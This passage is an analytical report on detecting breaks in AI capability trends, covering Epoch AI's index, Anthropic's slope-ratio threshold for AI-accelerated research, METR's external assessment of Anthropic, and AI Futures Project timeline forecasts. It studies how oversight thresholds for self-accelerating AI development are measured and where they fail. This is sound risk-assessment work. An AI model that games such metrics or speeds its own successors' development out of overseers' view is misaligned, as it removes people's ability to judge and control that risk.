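A high rate isn't surprising, because the threshold applies to the ratio of the slopes without accounting for their uncertainty. With noise of 0.05 units, a slope measured between two models released three months apart has a standard error of about 0.28 units a year, half the true pace. The fit also searches over break dates, so it can land on the one that makes the recent slope look steepest. Unlike Hansen's critical values for productivity, a fixed ratio doesn't correct for this search. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

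How much an alarm should change a forecast depends on the prior. Assume that the method detects 90% of real doublings and gives false alarms 38% of the time. A forecaster who starts with a 10% probability of a doubling, about the yearly break rate in the processor record, should move to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.38} \approx 0.21.$$

Someone who already expects AI to speed up its own development might start at 50%. The table compares the two.

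| Result of the test | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, if 14% of quiet histories give one | 42% | 87% |
| Alarm, if 38% do | 21% | 70% |
| Alarm, if 54% do | 16% | 63% |
| No alarm, if 38% do | 2% | 14% |

At the average false-alarm rate, an alarm multiplies the odds of a doubling by only 2.4. Better detection would hardly help, since an alarm would raise the 10% prior to just 23% even if the method never missed a doubling. A second alarm a month later would add little, because it would come from almost the same data.

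The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it divides the odds by about six. That factor depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If the method detected only 70% of doublings, the absence of an alarm would halve the odds, and the forecaster who started at 50% would still be at 33%.

### The break of April 2024

When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real models released since 2023, it placed a break in April 2024. Growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a slope ratio of 1.95. This is just below their threshold of 2, so it doesn't count as a detection under their rule. A ratio of 2.01 would have been almost the same evidence, so a forecaster would do better to use the estimated ratio and its uncertainty than a yes-or-no result. Adding the few models with data from 2019 to 2022 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

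Epoch AI later repeated the exercise on the rescaled index, using 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 had set a new record. The best two-piece fit put the break at 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85 with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

The Bayesian information criterion favoured two lines over one by 5.7 to 1. That would raise a 10% prior probability of a break to 39%, and a 50% prior to 85%. About twenty months of data after the estimated break gave fairly good evidence of a change, but not enough to convince someone who had thought it unlikely.

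The real break would have been much harder to spot within three months than the simulated ones. By early July 2024, only three models had set records since the estimated break. The difference between the two fitted slopes had added about 1.8 points by then. The 90% interval for one of those models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, is more than six points wide even in the 2026 version of the index.

Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted at the start of September 2024, which misses the break, would have only slightly underestimated the following year's models. But the error grows with the forecast horizon. Over five years, the difference between 8.3 and 15.5 points a year adds up to 36 points, nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

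The interval from 1.3 to 3.1 describes the uncertainty in the size of the 2024 break, not how much the sizes of different breaks vary. A forecaster could easily misuse it in a simulation by drawing the size of the next break from it, which would assume that the next break must also be a speed-up.

### Eight curves and four measures

Neither analysis of the April 2024 break compared it with a smooth curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared more possibilities by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML.

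One curve was a single straight line. Another used two independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. A third used one line or two joined lines, whichever had the better BIC. The other five were smooth, accelerating curves, ranging from one that bent only slightly to one that became infinite at a finite date.

Epoch AI scored the curves by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with later models' scores. It then added one more data point, refitted the curves and repeated the test. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff. Extra parameters help a curve in this test only if they make its predictions more accurate.

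Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves also did well on each of these measures, so Epoch AI said it couldn't give a precise growth rate. The test covered six months, which is short for choosing between curves that may differ enormously after five years.

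The winning model also used information that the others didn't have, namely someone's sorting of the AI models into two groups. A forecaster in August 2024 couldn't have drawn the second line, because OpenAI hadn't yet released its first reasoning models. The result supports the view that a new kind of model changed the trend, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted when the change would come.

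WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check answers automatically. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the same slope ratio to every kind of AI ability.

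### Fourteen points a year against six

With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The ratio of the unrounded slopes is about 2.2.

| Analysis | Date of break | Growth before and after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models since 2023 | April 2024 | 0.352 and 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
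| Epoch AI, models from 2021 to 2025 | April 2024 | 8.3 and 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, two groups of models | September 2024, set by the first reasoning models | 6 and 14 points a year | 2.2 |

The last analysis allows the level to jump as well as the slope to change. In September 2024 the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other line, equal to almost nine months of progress at the slower pace. The faster line, extended backwards, crosses the slower one in early February 2024. A fit that requires its lines to meet would therefore tend to put the break several months too early, which may be why the two-piece fits put it in April. A simulation needs a separate probability for jumps of this kind, as with the jumps that AI Impacts counted.

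Reasoning models may not explain the whole change. Only five of the ten models used to fit the slower line came out before the first reasoning models. In Epoch AI's data, the non-reasoning record rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3 points a year. It then rose at 11 points a year, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The earlier pace is uncertain because GPT-4's interval runs from 121 to 130. Still, progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up too, and a single slope of 6 points a year hides this. According to Epoch AI's April report, the division isn't clean, because companies also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer within the same few months.

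The later analysis gives a rough idea of how long the next break would take to detect. Its trend reaches about 168 in mid-November 2026, when the 90% prediction band for a new record model runs from 164.5 to 174. If the pace had doubled at the start of September, the new trend would take almost six months to rise above the band, and if it had halved, nearly seven months to fall below it. These times are two or three times as long as in the simulations. Even then, one model outside the band would be weak evidence, since about one in ten would fall outside it without any break.

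The index adds little to an estimate of how often breaks occur. It has one clear break in about five years, and METR's series has a break at about the same time, based on many of the same models. A forecaster should therefore count the two breaks as one event.

### Does the scale stretch?

All these slope ratios assume that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, and that relative changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress. Critics object that the distances between models come partly from the equation. The scores show fairly reliably which of two models is better, but converting a difference in scores into points requires assuming a curve.

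The index assumes that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. If the harder benchmarks follow a differently shaped curve, the fit may stretch or squeeze the upper part of the scale, which would make steady progress look like a speed-up or a slowdown.

Suppose capability rises by a steady 10 points a year, and older benchmarks have a slope of 0.10 and newer ones 0.15. If the fit gave both a slope of 0.10, a year's progress on the newer benchmarks would look like 15 points. The slope ratio would then be 1.5, even though the pace had not changed.

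The fit estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so the difference should show up in the scores of models tested on both old and new ones. But few models have been tested on both, and the original method penalises large parameter values, which can pull the slopes closer together. One critic calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones with the penalty, and about twice as steep without it. If the second figure were right, the fit would overstate progress on the newer benchmarks by about a third. On this simple account, a ratio of 1.95 would fall to about 1.5, which is still above 1.

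The choice of benchmarks may have a similar effect. Many of those added since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of reasoning models, so the index may have shifted towards what the newer models do best. METR's suite could have the same problem, because it combines short, simple tasks with longer ones that need many steps. If so, the two series agree partly because they share a flaw. The lack of a speed-up on WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, fits this explanation and Epoch AI's equally well.

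Ho and colleagues made several checks that partly answer the objection. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about equally well. They also repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping a random group of benchmarks each time, and average growth stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases. These checks suggest that the long-run rise doesn't depend on one curve or a few benchmarks. They are less relevant to the 2024 break, because average growth can stay the same while the slopes before and after it change.

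Another check was for signs that companies had trained their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results AI companies publish than on others, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This makes it less likely that training for specific benchmarks produced the trend, but both groups of benchmarks could still favour reasoning models.

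A change in what the index measures isn't necessarily an error, either. If difficult and valuable work depends more on reasoning than easy work does, a good index should give reasoning more weight at the top of its scale. Even the critic who calculated the benchmark slopes expects the speed-up to remain with a different curve. A more direct test would be to score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release, then re-estimate the slope ratio.

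Someone who only wants to forecast the index can still reasonably start from 14 points a year if new benchmarks keep the same character, whether or not the scale stretches. The objection matters much more when a forecaster converts points into something else, such as the date when AI can do a researcher's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. The same caution applies when a company uses a slope ratio as a warning sign, as Anthropic does with its own version of the index.

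## Anthropic's slope ratio: a break estimate as a safety threshold

Anthropic tracks the slope of its capability trend because a sudden increase could mean its AI models have begun to speed up the development of their successors. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing risks from its models, has a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of progress. But the slope could change for other reasons, and a change that AI did cause might not last. The evidence that the slope changed is much stronger than the evidence about why it changed or how long the new pace will continue.

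### Three breakpoints and one new model

The measurement first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic shared this model only with selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company built the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index, from about 300 models, mostly in Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI figures aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

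Anthropic then fitted two joined lines to the scores of its own models, following Ho and colleagues. It used each model's best configuration and kept only the models that set a new company record, which left few data points. It tried three break dates, the releases of the three models before Mythos Preview. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one.

With the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026), it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slope barely changes because it is estimated from a long series of models. But Mythos Preview is the only model after Opus 4.6, so it alone determines the later slope when the break is there.

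Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after Opus 4.6, or a sixth of a year. Each point of error in Mythos Preview's score therefore changes the later slope by six points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. If the second line starts at Opus 4.5 instead, it covers 134 days and two later models, and the same error changes the ratio by about 0.14. If a new record model comes out every two months, the error in a slope measured over a year is about a tenth of the error in one measured over two months.

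The newest model's score also tends to be the least certain. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could help place it on the scale. The slope also depends on which date is used for each model. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. Dating it from then, but Opus 4.6 from its public release, would shrink the gap between them to 19 days and triple the slope. A company's release schedule can therefore change the ratio even when its research hasn't sped up.

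Anthropic tested the upward bend by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also re-estimated the index at each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. The bend remained, but its size varied significantly with the data and the method. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, and said it didn't know whether later models would stay on the new line.

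### Where Opus 4.7 landed

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was on the old trend. This is only weak evidence against a break, because Mythos Preview reportedly belongs to a larger class of model than Opus. The largest models may have moved above the old trend while smaller ones stayed on it.

Opus 4.7 illustrates a problem with counting only record-setting models. It scored below Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's rule would leave it out of the fit. The rule therefore keeps an unusually good model in the series but omits a later, lower-scoring model that returns to the old trend.

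The alternative to a lasting change in slope is a single jump in level, and in April 2026 nobody could have distinguished the two. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scores roughly 153 and Mythos Preview roughly 161, while the old trend would have reached about 156 by April. That puts Mythos Preview about five points, or four months of progress, ahead. If this lead was permanent but the old pace then resumed, growth measured from Opus 4.6 would look like three times the old rate after two months, 1.7 times after six months and 1.3 times after a year.

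### Why Anthropic didn't credit AI

In April, Anthropic's policy set two alternative tests for automated AI research. One was whether AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other was whether automation had dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The danger is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

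Anthropic used the slope ratio mainly to rule out such a loop. If progress as a whole hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up much. This is a sensible use of a method that often gave false alarms in Ho and colleagues' simulations. But when the ratio does rise, Anthropic has to look for the cause, and it gave four reasons for thinking the cause wasn't AI.

The most direct argument was that people had made the advances. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved, who said they had received no significant help from the weaker models of the time. If that is right, it nearly settles the matter for Mythos Preview, but the details are confidential, so outsiders can't check their account.

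Anthropic also pointed out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done before the model existed, so any help from AI must have come from its predecessors. For the same reason, the slope couldn't show whether Mythos Preview itself would speed up later research.

Anthropic's third reason was that productivity gains among staff do not speed up research proportionally, because research also needs computing power to test ideas. Technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic argued that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It estimated that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

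Anthropic investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself and found that the contributions were smaller than first claimed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

The productivity figure came from an informal, voluntary poll with 130 responses. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a true fourfold uplift to be as useful as every employee working four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings as well as coding. It considers an uplift that large very unlikely. In July, METR (2026) tried to estimate the uplift from code output. If researchers once spent half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code of the same quality, a standard economic model gives an uplift of $8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$. Other standard models also gave more than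 two.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold, but was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. Its main reason was that, in everyday experience, the model didn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The slope ratio therefore had little influence on the decision.

### The threshold from July 2026

Anthropic's policy, revised in July, now defines dramatic acceleration by two conditions, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

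The word "plausible" may matter as much as the number. In April, Anthropic asked whether AI alone had doubled the pace. If a company's pace doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace by a factor of only 1.8, which fails the April test but probably passes the July one.

In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements between models. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

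METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair, for the same reason as with Ho and colleagues' ratio of 1.95, which also fell just below a threshold of two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been more critical of the previous risk report. It found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the report's conclusion, partly because a small staff survey with coarse questions provided little evidence about risk.

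Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, still rated the risk from automated research as low and judged the model's effect on the pace of research to be in line with current trends. Two months later, the company warned in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. The scores included those of unreleased models, though METR didn't ask to try these models itself. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its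 models for the work.

METR's central estimate was that the pace had roughly doubled. Most of the team held this view, and it applies only to well-specified tasks. The baseline period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate drew on all the evidence, while the table covers only the benchmark index.

| METR's analysis of the index | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
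| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval reflects only errors in the models' scores. The estimates range from 1.1, which is hardly a break, to 2.9, largely because they use different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The public index has the same stretching-scale problem.

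If the main interval is read as a rough probability distribution, the ratio has about an even chance of being above two. The policy also uses a different baseline from METR's. METR noted that Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster. If the fastest earlier rate was 10% above METR's baseline, using that rate instead lowers a ratio of 1.9 to 1.7. But AI was already helping with some coding during the baseline period, so the pace without AI help may have been slower than METR's baseline.

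METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent speed-up is a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, which would make comparisons misleading. For a forecast of the best AI from any company, 1.4 is the more relevant starting point. That ratio represents a further speed-up after the one in 2024, because METR's baseline starts at about the time of that break.

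The unreleased models provide the best evidence that the slope changed. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models added more recent points and raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. A single jump would have to equal about 0.9 years of progress at the old pace to produce a ratio of 1.9 over a full year, but Mythos Preview's lead in April was only about a third of a year.

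Outsiders can't check all of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Midway through the work, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

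### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and stressed that this was very uncertain. The 80% is a share of the speed-up, not the probability that AI caused it. With a ratio of 1.9, that share would mean AI raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline. At the ends of the ratio's 95% interval, the figure would be 1.4 or 2.4.

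METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a rival explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's account in April, since human research could have started the acceleration and AI sustained it.

The date of a break can rule out causes that came after it, but it can't distinguish between hiring, new research ideas and better AI tools, which all arrived at around the same time. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much of the change was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The best way to separate these causes would be to compare Anthropic with a similar company that doesn't use AI in its research, but all the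 leading developers do.

Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, approached the question from the other direction. She accepted that AI had roughly doubled the pace and worked out how much it must be speeding up researchers:

- Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If each provides half of the growth and compute stays on its old path, software must improve three times as fast to double the total, since $0.5 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2$. If software provides two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up.
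- Better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast therefore takes a labour uplift of four to nine times.
- As researchers use up the easier ideas, each further improvement takes more work. Cotra therefore guessed that the uplift must now be about tenfold.

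In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra found this surprisingly close to her tenfold figure, but METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji reactions, as very loose evidence. The result also depends on how much a labour uplift speeds up progress, and Cotra's estimate of this is far from Anthropic's April estimate. The table assumes that the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of the labour uplift, and does not account for ideas becoming harder to find.

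| Labour uplift needed to double the pace | Pace with the 4-fold uplift from the earlier poll | Pace with the 12-fold uplift from October |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (low end of Cotra's range) | 2.0 times | 3.5 times |
| 9-fold (high end of Cotra's range) | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| About 40-fold (Anthropic in April) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

If Anthropic's April estimate was right, even a true 12-fold uplift wouldn't double the pace. The polls therefore can't establish AI's share of the speed-up, even if staff judged their own productivity correctly.

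Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the July threshold. That is a reasonable reading given her summary of the policy, because the central estimate of the slope ratio is about two and AI is clearly a plausible cause. The weakest step is the comparison with Anthropic's fastest earlier rate, which METR's published ratios don't measure.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied to METR's assessment on social media. Brinsa reports that he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster.

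### Whether the faster pace will last

METR's ratio covers only one year at the faster pace, so it doesn't show how such a period ends. Forecasters have to use the cause of the faster pace to estimate how long it will last. The effect of a burst of hiring or a single research advance would fade after a time, but the effect of AI assistance could keep growing as the models improve.

Even so, a new pace caused entirely by AI wouldn't necessarily last. By Cotra's reasoning, the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the pace steady, because ideas get harder to find and the number of human researchers grows only at about its old rate. Progress would gradually slow towards its earlier rate if the uplift levelled off at tenfold, but would keep accelerating if each new model helped substantially more than the last.

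*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR considered. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers had seen early signs that this might change soon. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy, so the index may be slow to show the next change in pace.

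If the ratio stayed at 1.9 for the next three years, they would bring as much progress as 5.7 years at the old pace. If the old pace returned after one year, the total would be 3.9 years' worth. If the pace instead rose by a further factor of 1.9 at the start of the second and third years, the total would be about 12. METR's interval for the past year provides almost no evidence about which of these is most likely. As with the readings of METR's time horizon, a simulation should therefore draw the cause of the speed-up first, then a duration consistent with that cause.

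## The AI Futures Model: break assumptions from judgment and from a benchmark

The AI Futures Project, a research group, publishes Monte Carlo forecasts of when AI will take over AI research. The pace of progress can change during its simulations, but the forecasters chose most of the probabilities of these changes by judgment. In October 2026, a new benchmark provided a measured value for one of these inputs. Using that value makes very fast progress much more likely in the model, if a rate observed for less than a year continues.

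### Three shapes for the trend

The group's first forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. It estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods forecast when METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was 15 minutes in March 2025, would reach the length a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median estimate of that length was ten years of working time, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

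Lifland and Jurkovic's input distribution for the doubling time had a median of about 4.5 months and an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. In METR's data, the doubling time was seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024. They trusted the longer trend more, but the recent one was faster, so they chose a value between the two.

Each simulation also drew one of three shapes for the trend. The last column of the table applies the median doubling time to Lifland's ten-year requirement and leaves out the rest of the model.

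| Growth of the time horizon | Lifland's probability | Jurkovic's probability | Time to a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% | 3.1 years |
| Every doubling takes the same time | 45% | 50% | 6.1 years |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 10% | 10% | 14 years |

Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for expecting growth to speed up. First, METR's trend had been faster since 2024, although on few data points. Second, people seem to find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks, because one-month and two-month tasks need much the same planning skills. They weren't sure that the second reason applied to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

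The accelerating shape has a drastic consequence. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take

$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}.$$

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, regardless of the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Raising that requirement from ten years to 1,200 years delays the result by 31 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only four months if it shrinks. Starting at one minute instead of 15 also matters little, delaying the result by less than three months. In close to half of Lifland's simulations, the assumed shape of the trend largely determined the date.

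### The criticism and the reply

The pseudonymous critic titotal published the best-known objections in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which disputed the arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, among other things. Another critic, Peter Johnson, suggested changes, and Lifland revised the model in May 2025.

The revised simulation let growth begin to accelerate at any point, instead of fixing the shape of the trend at the start, and the chance of this rose as the time horizon got longer. That amounts to a hazard for a break that depends on the length of the time horizon rather than the regime's age. This change moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder five months later, and a better treatment of diminishing returns to research effort moved it 13 months later. With some smaller changes, the median went from August 2027 to February 2029.

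*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that the original model had important limitations and some errors. Fixing everything titotal and Johnson pointed out moved the median to November 2029, 27 months later than in the first version.

One of the errors was in how the simulation increased AI's contribution to research over time. In one of the forecasters' examples, AI should speed up research by a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code used 3.06. This error alone shifted the median by about nine months, more than the revised treatment of acceleration did.

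The forecasters replied that without a model they would have only intuition, and that combining the two was better. This defence is reasonable, since critics could find the errors only because the assumptions and code were public. But it doesn't make the model's output more reliable than its inputs. Lifland had put his own overall median at 2030, partly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found, and later thought this looked more accurate than the model's result.

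### A doubling time between two trends

The AI Futures Model replaced this forecast in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes several ways in which the trend can bend. It would bend down if growth in computing power, investment and hiring slowed, and up if AI sped up AI research. The model simulates these causes, so some changes of pace follow from other inputs and don't need a separate probability.

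Whether longer time horizons get easier to reach is still a matter of judgment. The forecasters argue that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the time horizon must become infinite at some point. That is a good argument against a permanent exponential trend, but it doesn't show that doubling times are getting shorter now. The horizon could double at a steady pace for years and then jump to infinity when a new kind of system no longer does worse on longer tasks.

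For the present doubling time, Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo both used a median of 5.5 months. One reader objected that the recent speed-up might be temporary, a concern similar to one in *METR Time Horizons*. One of the forecasters replied that the uncertainty in the doubling time allowed for this, and noted that the median was slower than the trend since 2024.

Using a slower median only partly substitutes for modelling a temporary boost. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months for one year and every seven months after that. It doubles 6.9 times in three years, close to the 6.5 doublings from a steady doubling time of 5.5 months. But 3.4 of those doublings happen in the first year, compared with 2.2 at the steady rate. A forecaster who saw that first year would probably conclude that 5.5 months was too slow and shorten the estimate just as the boost was ending.

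By April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had lowered the median doubling time to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, because METR's new task suite gave a faster trend and new models had kept to that trend. Ten doublings would take 40 months at Kokotajlo's new rate, compared with 55 at his old one. His median date for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he also reduced the time horizon he thought full automation required from three years to one. The data up to April would have looked the same whether the new models reflected a lasting change or a temporary one.

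In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, the forecasters described two serious weaknesses of the time horizon: nobody knows what length corresponds to automated coding, and disagreement about faster-than-exponential growth can lead to vastly different forecasts. They now gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

In the simple version of this method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2 and assumed that coding would be fully automated at 20, so uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months at his median doubling time of five months. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after correcting for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate partly in deference to colleagues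 who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the same growth would take 15 months.

### A result outside the model's range

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI had made progress there 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

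In response, the forecasters kept the model and its input distributions but used only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. Among these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that makes human researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because that implied slower growth than in most of the other matching futures.

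Filtering is a form of Bayes' rule, and it works well if the model is right. But a result with a prior probability below 4% is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster had been 90% confident in the model, and gave the remaining 10% to some other model in which a speed-up this large had a 30% chance. After METR's report, the probability that the AI Futures Model was wrong would be

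$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.04} \approx 0.45.$$

Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had been too slow but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried simpler methods. Extending the recent growth in research ability in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. In their overall forecasts, they all thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

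Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people changed their forecasts too quickly. METR's report didn't rule out that Anthropic sped up because its compute for experiments grew faster than usual. Tadepalli calculates that if this compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have sped up 1.24-fold without any extra help from AI. AI and all other causes would then account for a factor of about 1.6 in a twofold speed-up. Tadepalli considers such growth very likely, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive.

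Tadepalli also doubts the reported uplift. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep using the newest models instead of an older one, GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The two companies may differ, and GPT-5.2 is a much better fallback than no AI, but the gap is too large to ignore.

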